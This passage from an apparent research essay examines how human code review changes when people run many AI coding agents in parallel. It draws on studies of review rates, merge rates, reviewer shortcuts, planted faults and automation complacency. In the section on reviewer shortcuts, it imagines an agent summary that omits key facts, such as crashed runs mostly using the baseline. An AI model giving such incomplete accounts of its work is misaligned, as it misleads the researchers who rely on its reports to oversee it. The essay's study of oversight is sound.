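In August, Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 research and engineering staff at Microsoft, nearly all of whom called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at parallel work. The tool plans which tasks can run together, logs each session, and shows on one screen which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer. Each participant spent 20 minutes on one small web application with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes on another with only GitHub Copilot, where they could still open as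 many sessions as they liked. The researchers varied the order and which application went with each setup.

Each application came with six tickets. Two required changes to the same file, two had to be done in order, and two were independent.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
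| Participants who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once (mean) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The 63% rise in tickets per minute and the extra agent were statistically significant. The small rises in control and in success at redirecting agents were not, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest effect. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose their ordinary tools. One said that with the plan in view there was a tendency to keep going and inspect less deeply.

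Nobody had to review or merge the code. The researchers checked only that each finished ticket matched a real change in the code, which is a much weaker test than checking that the change was correct.

The experiment shows that people can reach a limit before they review anything. Participants using ordinary tools had no review to do, yet they still peaked at 2.31 agents on average. Making the agents easier to track raised both that number and the output, so participants were limited at least partly by the difficulty of keeping track of agents. The true limit could have been higher than 3.25, because only about four of the six tickets could sensibly run together, and people who finished all six early had nothing left to start.

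Whether the gain would remain with real review depends on how long each review takes. Participants finished a ticket about every 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and every 2.2 minutes with it. Someone who needed five minutes to review each ticket would have fallen behind in both cases, and ParallelPilot would only have made the queue longer. If a glance were enough, most of the gain might remain. Checking a baseline for leaked test data takes far longer than five minutes, so a researcher with tasks like that would probably fall behind either way.

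### How much people leave to agents

The number of agents someone can run also depends on how much of the work needs no supervision. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some took the phrase to mean work that needed no checking, while others included work that needed light oversight. They preferred to delegate tasks whose results were easy to verify. Even so, some respondents kept a few Claude instances running constantly, and one estimated that at least 70% of the job had shifted to reviewing and revising code. The survey wasn't anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to respond.

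Those answers are now mainly of historical interest, because the models available then were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Agents were already becoming more independent. Between February and August 2025, the average number of actions in the longest run Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 per transcript, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

The laboratories have since measured delegation in other ways. Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a Claude Code session but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. At OpenAI, in the six months to July 2026, more than half of the successful research tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These interventions matter for parallel work because each one can come while the researcher is reviewing something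 else.

Output has also risen, by people's own estimates. The State of AI, a website, reports that Anthropic polled 130 research staff in 2026 and that their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. That figure doesn't show how many agents they ran or how closely they checked the results.

### Two developers' limits

Individual accounts give more detail about what sets the number, but they are anecdotes from people who chose to write about their own habits. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) put his ceiling in April at three to four agents, depending on how complex the tasks were. He was tired by switching between tasks, making constant small decisions, and worrying that an agent he hadn't looked at for twenty minutes was going wrong. He suggests that people watch the quality of their reviewing and treat a drop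 in confidence about what they are accepting as the sign that they have too many agents.

For a two-hour session with three agents, he gives each one a task whose output he can review in 30 minutes. That comes to 90 minutes of review, which leaves half an hour for briefing and questions. With a fourth task of the same size, review alone would take the full two hours.

Rémy Duthu, a developer at Mergify, which sells tools for merging code, argued in March 2026 that two agents were his limit. Eleven weeks later he was sometimes running a dozen, as he recounts in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (Duthu, 2026). The agents had become better at finishing a task from a clear goal, and a new screen in Claude Code showed him which session was waiting for him and made old ones easy to find. On a normal day he had at least ten sessions going, but hardly ever more than two needed his attention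 within the same five minutes. In terms of the fan-out formula, unattended time had gone up, but two interruptions at once still disrupted him as much as before.

His dozen sessions aren't directly comparable with METR's averages because he keeps each one open until its change has been merged and deployed. The count therefore probably includes some that have finished and are waiting for a reviewer. His output was also lower than a dozen agents might suggest. In three weeks he closed around thirty small backlog issues this way, or about two per working day, on top of his other work.

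Duthu also wrote that review had got worse. He checked the agents' pull requests himself, but his teammates had to review them too, and he admitted that he had reduced his own effort partly by increasing theirs. He wasn't sure that all thirty issues had been worth their attention. For simple changes, the team was starting to check that the code did what the issue asked and trust the rest, but he didn't know yet whether that would work. A researcher who went from two agents to twelve on her own project would have to do all the reading herself unless her coauthors helped.

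## What happens to review when agents multiply the number of changes?

Duthu could run a dozen agents partly because his teammates read what the agents produced. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change across a whole company, an unnamed mid-sized seller of business software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company put no limit on their use of Claude Code or Cursor, an AI code editor. Ten months later, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer left a comment had fallen by almost half.

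### Separating AI from everything else

He and colleagues had company records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. They couldn't just compare developers who used AI with those who didn't, because the early adopters had opened far more pull requests than their colleagues before they adopted it. Comparing the company before and after the order would also have been misleading, because the pressure to hit the target began at the same time.

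The study instead uses staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. It is "staggered" because developers started in different months. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. Her output rose 30%, but it would probably have risen 10% anyway, which leaves a gain of about 18% (1.3 divided by 1.1).

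This method works only if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output did not rise significantly before they adopted AI, which supports that assumption. But if developers tended to start using AI in the same month that they decided to work differently, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of that decision.

Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and the gain was larger for those who went on to use it more. At the level of use in April 2026, the estimated gain was 46%. Average output per active developer had more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The rest of that rise reached AI users and non-users alike, so the study can't determine how much of it came from AI. When He and colleagues instead treated the gain as a single step, their estimates ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the comparison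 group and the adjustment for company-wide trends.

The company's review practices, however, changed for everyone at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. The company-wide review figures therefore show only how one company differed before and after the change, and something other than AI could have contributed to the difference.

### Who read the extra code

By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

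He and colleagues call a review *substantive* if it includes at least one comment written by a human, and call an approval without one *silent*. The share of pull requests with a substantive review also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at around half. A reviewer who approves silently may have read the change carefully or not at all.

Because the total grew so much, these percentages don't show how many reviews people did. The table applies them to a company that starts with 100 pull requests, and assumes that the growth in volume and the changes in review cover the same dates.

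| Most thorough human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Of the 210 extra pull requests, only about 26 received a substantive review. Another 96 received a silent approval, and no human reviewed the remaining 88.

The number of substantive reviews rose by about two thirds, mostly because there were more reviewers. The number per reviewer rose by only about 11%. Similarly, the company's own records show that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each review also covered more code, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

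Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a merge. That figure compares pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusts for size. The AI-labeled pull requests also waited about 15% longer for the first review and drew 9% more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret this as a review backlog, but reviewers may also have found AI-written code harder to understand, or developers may have given AI the more complicated tasks.

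### Review was the limit only at the old standard

Review could still have limited the company even though its output doubled, because people read less of each batch of changes. If the company had kept giving 39% of pull requests a substantive review, the 65 substantive reviews in the table would have been enough for only 167 pull requests instead of 310. Nearly all of the growth to 167 would have come from the extra reviewers.

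Under the old standard, review would therefore probably have been the main limit on how many changes the company could merge, and the company avoided that limit by accepting a lower standard. Nobody had to decide this openly, because the target counted all merged pull requests equally, whether reviewers had checked them carefully or approved them without comment.

Waiting times support this explanation. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile of the time from first commit (a saved set of changes) to merge, which the slowest tenth of pull requests exceed. This figure rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a substantive review, it rose from about 63 hours before the increase in volume to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall time fell because fewer pull requests went through this slower queue. Late in the study,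 the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

Comments may also have dropped because AI reviewers caught the small problems that people used to point out, or because the code needed fewer corrections. Some silent approvals surely followed careful reading. In any of these cases, the standard of review fell less than the comment counts suggest, and the estimate of 167 is too low. But these explanations don't explain why the queue for substantive review stayed slow even after its share of the work had fallen so much.

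If a lone researcher substantively reviewed 39% of her results and her agents then tripled her output, the same number of reviews would cover about 13%. She would also have no colleagues to notice if she stopped reading the results.

### What reverts and quick fixes can't detect

If the company was merging more faulty code, it should have had to undo or repair more of it, so he and his colleagues looked for both. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the number of reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, while the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8.

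To measure quick fixes, the study checked whether a pull request's author opened a bug fix in the same codebase within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labeled pull requests than after others. But authors also opened new-feature pull requests 4.8 points more often, so they seem simply to have been busier. After adjusting for this, the study found no significant difference in bug fixes at one week or two.

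These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they can't rule out a slower decline. The quick-fix measure misses faults that a colleague repaired or that surfaced a month later. Neither measure detects code that works but is hard to change. Developers can also replace bad code without formally reverting it, and they revert good code for reasons such as a redesign, so *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) doesn't use reverts as a main outcome.

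Both measures also depend on someone noticing the fault. If people read less, they may find fewer faults, so the revert rate can stay flat while faults in the code increase. In the study, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, which could reflect either more faults or better upkeep. He and colleagues had no access to the company's bug reports, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones.

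A flat revert rate would be much weaker evidence of code quality in research than at a software company, where customers complain when something breaks. A research codebase often has no users besides the people who wrote it, and many of its faults don't break anything. If the data loader skips some files, the model still trains and still gets a score.

### From code written to software released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) study what happens to the extra code after developers write it. They combined Microsoft's usage data with public GitHub activity for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would have hidden part of the effect.

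The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a pull request. The table shows the increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, according to the May 2026 version of the paper. The last column adds the three effects together.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Combined, as a multiple of earlier output |
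|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 1.3 |

A release is a packaged version of a program for people to use. The paper's main finding is that 180% more commits led to only 30% more releases. This slightly overstates the gap because the commit figure includes autonomous agents and the release figure doesn't. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues left these agents out of the release figure because they can't release software themselves. Without them, commits rise by about 145%.

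Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort. In the standard form of such a model, with x as the multiple by which the previous stage's output grows and human effort unchanged, the next stage's output grows by a multiple of

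(0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The weight of 0.75 is also the paper's estimate. If x is 3.28, as for lines of code with autocomplete, the next stage grows by about 55%, close to the 51% the study measured in the number of files changed. Even with unlimited code, the next stage could grow by only 59%. Amdahl's law gives a ceiling for similar reasons. The authors caution that their model is highly stylized, and they fitted it only to the autocomplete results.

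Most of the gap between growth in code and growth in releases appears before anyone else reviews the work. With interactive agents, lines of code grow to 8.4 times their old level, but pull requests opened grow to only 1.65 times, a fivefold difference. Releases grow to 1.2 times, a further difference of a factor of about 1.4. Review by other people can explain at most part of that second, smaller difference.

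Some of the first drop may come from review in a broader sense, because developers often check an agent's code before they open a pull request. But agents also write longer code for the same job, and people abandon some of what they try. The study can't separate these explanations.

Between a pull request and a release, people also have to test the product, polish it and decide whether anyone wants it. One release can contain many changes, so a team could ship far more code without releasing more often. Demirer told Eastwood that some of the bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people have to do because AI isn't good at them.

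Even a release doesn't guarantee users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were worse or people had no more attention to give them.

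The study has no direct counterpart in research, where a paper or a tested result would replace the release. The early part of the chain is probably similar, since researchers also write code that never leads to a result. The later part may include waiting for training runs, which doesn't appear in a software project's public record.

Companies that sell software tools publish similar figures from their customers' data, and they have an interest in making the problem look serious. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose 98%, review time rose 91% and software delivery stayed flat. The paper treats industry reports as supplementary evidence because of possible sponsorship bias. An O'Reilly article describes data from CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing code. Across 28 million automated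 runs, activity surged on branches (separate copies of the code where developers prepare changes), while throughput on the main version was flat or falling. Both findings fit a review bottleneck, but longer review times can come from waiting as well as reading, and code can stall on a branch because its tests fail.

### Agent pull requests in public repositories

Public code repositories provide evidence from many more projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) describes AIDev, a dataset that records close to a million pull requests by agents in under a year, across more than 100,000 repositories. Agents' share of all pull requests can still be small. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 489 popular Python projects in which agents had been active, up to November 2025, and found that agents had opened only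 about 4% of the 220,612 pull requests.

The share of these pull requests that people accept depends heavily on the agent. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers only bug fixes. All three studies use data from AIDev, so they don't independently confirm one another. The table gives the share of pull requests merged.

| Author | Kraishan, all tasks | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, closed requests only | Alam and colleagues, bug fixes |
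|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 90% | 82% |
| Cursor | 65% | 54% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 76% | 57% |
| Devin | 54% | 38% | 43% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 69% | 42% |
| All agents | 71% | 77% | 65% |
| Humans | 76% | not listed | not included |

A merge rate can be low for reasons other than reviewers judging the code to be bad. Alam and colleagues read 326 bug fixes that projects had closed without merging. The most common reason, at 22%, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Failing tests accounted for 18% and wrong or incomplete fixes for 15%. Duplicates are a particular risk with parallel agents because two of them can easily repair the same fault, and someone may have to read both fixes to find out.

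A merge rate also depends on who has permission to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents (almost all Devin) with humans in five repositories and found that projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the humans'. Once somebody other than the author had approved a pull request, the rates were nearly the same, at 95% and 96%. Approval was less common for agents, but much of the gap came from people merging their own work without it. Among pull requests that nobody else had approved, 61% of the humans' were merged, usually by their authors, compared with 12% of the agents'.

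Merge rates also depend on which projects use agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests from agents whose involvement wasn't disclosed, compared with 78.9% from humans. But within the same repository, the agents' pull requests were about four percentage points less likely to be merged. The agents' overall rate is higher because people use them more in projects that accept nearly all pull requests.

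### How often nobody reviews

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full history of pull requests in a sample of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human pull requests.

This is the opposite of what happened at He's company, where people reviewed a shrinking share of changes. Both findings could be right. Many public projects were trying agents for the first time in mid-2025 and may have become more careful after bad experiences. The company had a target to meet and was handling three times its earlier volume. An open-source maintainer with too much to read can also leave a pull request open for months, which a company with a target can't easily do.

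Different definitions of review can also produce very different figures. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests within the same repositories and found recorded reviews on 71% of the agents' pull requests, a slightly higher share than for humans. But in 58% of those reviewed, the only reviewers were AI tools. That leaves about 30% of all agent pull requests with a recorded review by a person. Agarwal and colleagues' figure of 14% without review might suggest a much higher share, but the two studies cover different samples, and Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged pull requests. Maintainers can also read a change carefully without leaving a record.

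Even people may not be judging the code when they comment. In the same comparison, about a quarter of human review comments on agent pull requests were commands to an agent. Counting comments would give "fix the failing test" the same weight as a careful objection to the design.

### Why agents' work can merge faster and take longer to review

Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agent pull requests several times faster than human ones, while He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests spent longer in review. These results measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

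The largest difference is probably skipped review. As an invented example, suppose that people review every one of 100 human pull requests, and that each takes ten hours to merge. They merge 60 of 100 agent pull requests within minutes without reading them, and take twelve hours over each of the other 40. The median agent pull request then merges within minutes and the average takes about five hours, even though the reviewed ones take 20% longer than human ones. The 20% figure from He measures time from the first human review, so it excludes pull requests that no person looked at.

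The size of a pull request also matters. In Kraishan's data, the median Codex pull request changed 63 lines, while the median Claude Code pull request changed 495. Codex produced about two thirds of all the agent pull requests, so it dominates any average. Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. Kraishan and colleagues adjusted for size, which removes most of the advantage that agents get from small tasks.

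People also choose which tasks and projects to use agents for. If they give agents simple, well-specified fixes in projects with relaxed rules, the changes will merge quickly whoever wrote them. He et al. reduced the influence of differences between people and projects by comparing each developer's AI-authored work with the same developer's other work in the same month.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many merged human ones and got a less dramatic result. Most of the differences they found in size, review, time to integrate and other measures were too small to matter much in practice. The speed advantage may therefore depend a good deal on which agents and projects a study includes.

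In Kraishan's data, fast merging and light review also appear to go together, though only loosely. Codex had the highest merge rate, and only 5.4% of its pull requests had review records, compared with 51.2% for Copilot, which had the lowest merge rate. Yet 6.1% of Codex's merged changes were followed by a revert within 90 days, against 11.5% for humans. Codex may have done good work on simple tasks, or nobody may have looked closely enough to find the faults. The measure is also crude, because it counts only reverts that can be identified by their description, and only in the file that the pull request changed most.

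The most relevant result for a lone researcher may be Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the person who started the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than humans' work if that person counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as the author. A researcher who directs her own agents and merges their work is in the same position. However carefully she reads, she is checking work she asked for against her own idea of what it should do.

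## What do people miss when they review faster?

The errors that get into a codebase depend on what reviewers skip when they are short of time. The drop in substantive reviews at He's company doesn't show which errors got through. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at one technology company, and found that they often replaced a full reading with something quicker. A researcher with four agents can take the same shortcuts, and each lets through a different kind of error.

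### Four shortcuts

Skimming is the obvious way to deal with a large change. One developer in Dhanorkar's study glanced over the name and inputs of every function and asked the agent about any that seemed out of place. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a big pull request, to check that the main parts were there and connected. Checks like these can catch a missing or unnecessary part, but they are much worse at catching a sensibly named part whose code is wrong. A reviewer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but caused a new fault in how people view their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. In an ablation, the equivalent might be a tidy new training script that gives the two versions being compared different learning rates.

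*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Whether the author was labeled as a human or an AI made no detectable difference.

Skimming is also tempting when an agent returns a corrected version. The agent may have changed other things, so the developers in Dhanorkar's study felt they had to read everything again. Someone who rereads only the requested correction will miss any other edits.

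Reading the agent's plan or summary is quicker still. One developer corrected anything they disliked in the plan and didn't care what the agent did between the plan and the end result. Reviewers who work this way miss errors that the plan or summary leaves out or gets wrong. An agent might correctly report that a figure leaves out crashed runs but not mention that nearly all of those runs used the baseline. Another developer was reassured when an agent's changes matched the reasons it had given for them, but the reasons could have been wrong too.

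Reviewers who approve without comment usually haven't asked the author anything, and some errors come to light only when somebody asks. One of Newman's interviewees kept finding additions that nobody seemed to need. When the interviewee asked whether the author had meant to include them, the answer was often no. Such code may work, but it still has to be maintained. A research agent that drops outliers before averaging may have made a defensible choice, but the researcher should know that it made one.

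The last shortcut is to check only some of the results, which usually catches common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose the agents return 40 runs and the researcher picks eight at random to check thoroughly. She has a 92% chance of finding at least one bad run if a bug has spoiled ten of the 40, but only a 36% chance if it has spoiled two. People also tend to check the results that surprise them, so a wrong result that agrees with the hypothesis may be the least likely to get checked.

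### An experiment with planted faults

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and an agent that wrote the code. Two tasks had correct code, two had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent fault that the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with a usable result.

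Most of them had tried to check the code. The table shows how far they got.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

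In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and neither might a sensible test of a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero, but the participant first had to think that refunds might go wrong.

In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a fault (79%), they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Osmani's advice to treat falling confidence as a sign of having too many agents may therefore fail when people need it most. How thorough people thought they had been, compared with their other tasks, was a better guide to whether they had missed something. On average, the 16 participants who caught one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they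 caught the fault.

They also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the fault, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the others. Fixing a fault takes time too, so this doesn't show that another five minutes would have revealed the faults they missed. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

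The 39% is not an estimate for research code. The tasks were short, one participant admitted trying less hard because little was at stake, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The table is more useful, because a researcher can just as easily rerun a script, see a reasonable number and never test the assumption that is wrong.

### What reviewers at one company report

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. They asked how often reviewers ran into various problems and whether this had changed since people began writing code with AI.

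| Problem | At least half the time | More than before AI | Less than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
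| The code broke conventions of style or architecture | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| The author should have caught the problems | 31% | 35% | 28% |
| The description lacked context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The same kinds of mistakes kept appearing | 23% | 24% | 32% |
| The author's changes didn't address my comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |

The first five problems had become significantly more common, and the last three significantly less common. The three in between showed no clear change, and neither did merges that went ahead before someone could review them as they had wanted to. Of those asked, 56% said reviewing drained them more than before and 24% disagreed, while 53% said they had less patience and focus for it and 19% disagreed.

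The combination of better descriptions and more subtle errors could be a problem, because a clear description makes it more tempting to skip the code, where a subtle error would be. Some interviewees, though, complained that the descriptions often left out why the author had made a change.

Only 9% of the people invited gave usable responses, and 6% finished the survey. People annoyed about review may have been more likely to answer, and those with the longest queues may not have had time. The before-and-after figures come from roughly 240 to 320 people each, because most respondents didn't see those questions. These figures also rely on people's memories of how things used to be. Nobody counted the errors, and respondents could report only those that someone had noticed.

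If a lone researcher can't explain a change, she may not find out until a coauthor asks about it.

### Do people read agents' work more carefully?

Reviewers could make up for some of this by being stricter with AI-written code, and many say they are. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61% said they required more evidence to approve an AI-authored pull request than a human-authored one. If some uncertainty remained, 44% said they would block an AI's pull request, while 19% would block a human's.

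Project records show less evidence that people take extra care with agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that people took part in the recorded review of 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones in the same repositories. Among pull requests with any recorded review, people were the only reviewers for 8% of the agents' and 25% of the humans'. In a wider set of 33,596 agent pull requests from popular projects, 61% had no recorded review. These counts are a poor measure of how thorough the reviews were, because they leave out silent approvals and include comments as brief as "looks good to me".

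*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that people checked the AI-generated code more closely or that it needed more correction. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds at their company.

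The survey and the records can both be accurate, because a reviewer may want more evidence about each AI-written change but not have time to get it when there are twice as many changes to review.

Researchers seem to have relied on fairly informal checks even before they had many agents. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 accounts from the summer of 2025, in which researchers each described one task they had used AI for and how they had judged the result. They mentioned running the code in 53% of the accounts, automated tests in 3% and review by another person in 2%, though they may have done more than they mentioned. As in Dissanayake's experiment, confidence was a poor guide, since people's confidence in their own evaluations had no reliable connection with the checks they described.

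Running the code won't reveal that a data loader skips files, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that scientists often don't know in advance what a correct result should look like. So evidence from commercial software may well understate how much researchers miss in a quick review.

### Complacency and fading attention

People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to check it less closely than they should, which psychologists call *automation complacency*. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. A researcher directing parallel agents is in this position, because each result she reviews competes for her attention with the next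 agent's question.

The review also covers *automation bias*, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Training and instructions don't prevent this, and it affects teams as well as individuals. A second reader may therefore help less than expected, especially if both start from the same reassuring summary.

Attention also fades with time. People watching for something rare, such as a blip on a radar screen, generally miss more the longer they watch. Reviewing a good agent's work is similar, because most of it is fine.

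Reviewing less carefully as agents improve is not necessarily a mistake, though. Suppose 20% of results are wrong and a reviewer misses a quarter of the errors. She then misses 5 errors in every 100 results. If only 2% are wrong and she misses three quarters of the errors, she misses 1.5 in every 100. She misses a larger share of the errors but fewer in total, as long as she reviews no more than about three times as many results.

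Evidence about complacency with AI agents is still thin. In Dissanayake's experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This looks like alertness wearing off after a single success, but only six people contributed to the second figure. Across all tasks, people did about equally well whether the silent fault came before the visible failure (39%) or after it (40%).

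Feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had passed, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but recognized the fault more often when they did. Growing familiarity with the tasks could also explain the improvement. A researcher seldom gets feedback like this, because nobody tells her which errors she has accepted.

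In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that human review gets worse over time, because people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying attention to what they approve, and people who hand over their work gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. Their position paper draws on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation. Nobody has yet done a study long enough to show whether people who run parallel agents get worse at reviewing.

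### The search for a safe reading speed

The best-known attempt to work out how fast someone can review code without missing too much took place at Cisco in the 2000s. Jason Cohen, whose company Smart Bear made the review software, told Dr. Dobb's that the study covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months. An article on CMCrossroads gives the resulting advice, which is to review about 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, and to go no faster than 500 lines an hour. The size limit rests on the finding that reviewers caught fewer defects per line when they had more code to review. The speed limit comes from comparing defects found per line with review speed.

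By that standard, the median Claude Code pull request in Kraishan's data is too large for one review and would take an hour at the maximum speed.

The seller of the software ran the study, which has other serious weaknesses too. It counted only the defects that reviewers found, so it can't show how many they missed. Reviewers also chose their own speed, and they may have gone faster through simple code that had fewer defects.

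Part of the case for slowing down may be arithmetic. The study reported that reviewers found defects at a roughly constant hourly rate. If a reviewer finds ten defects an hour at any speed, that is five per 100 lines at 200 lines an hour, but only two per 100 at 500 lines an hour. Conley, in a critique of the study, doubted that the rate was constant because it should depend on the code and the reviewer's experience. The exact limits are therefore best treated as rules of thumb.

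### Did review ever find many bugs?

If reviewers never caught many bugs, it may not matter much that they now read less. The best support for this objection is Mäntylä and Lassenius's *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, which classified 759 defects that reviewers had found in nine industrial and 23 student code reviews. Three quarters of the defects had no effect on what the program visibly did, but fixing them made the code easier to understand and change.

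The other quarter still comes to about 190 defects that affected how the programs worked. The study covers only what reviewers found, so it doesn't show what share of all the bugs they caught or what would have happened without review. It supports the claim that most review findings aren't bugs, but not the claim that skipping review does little harm.

A research script that makes one figure and is never used again doesn't need to be easy to change, so many of the usual review comments would be wasted on it. But a single functional error could make the figure wrong.

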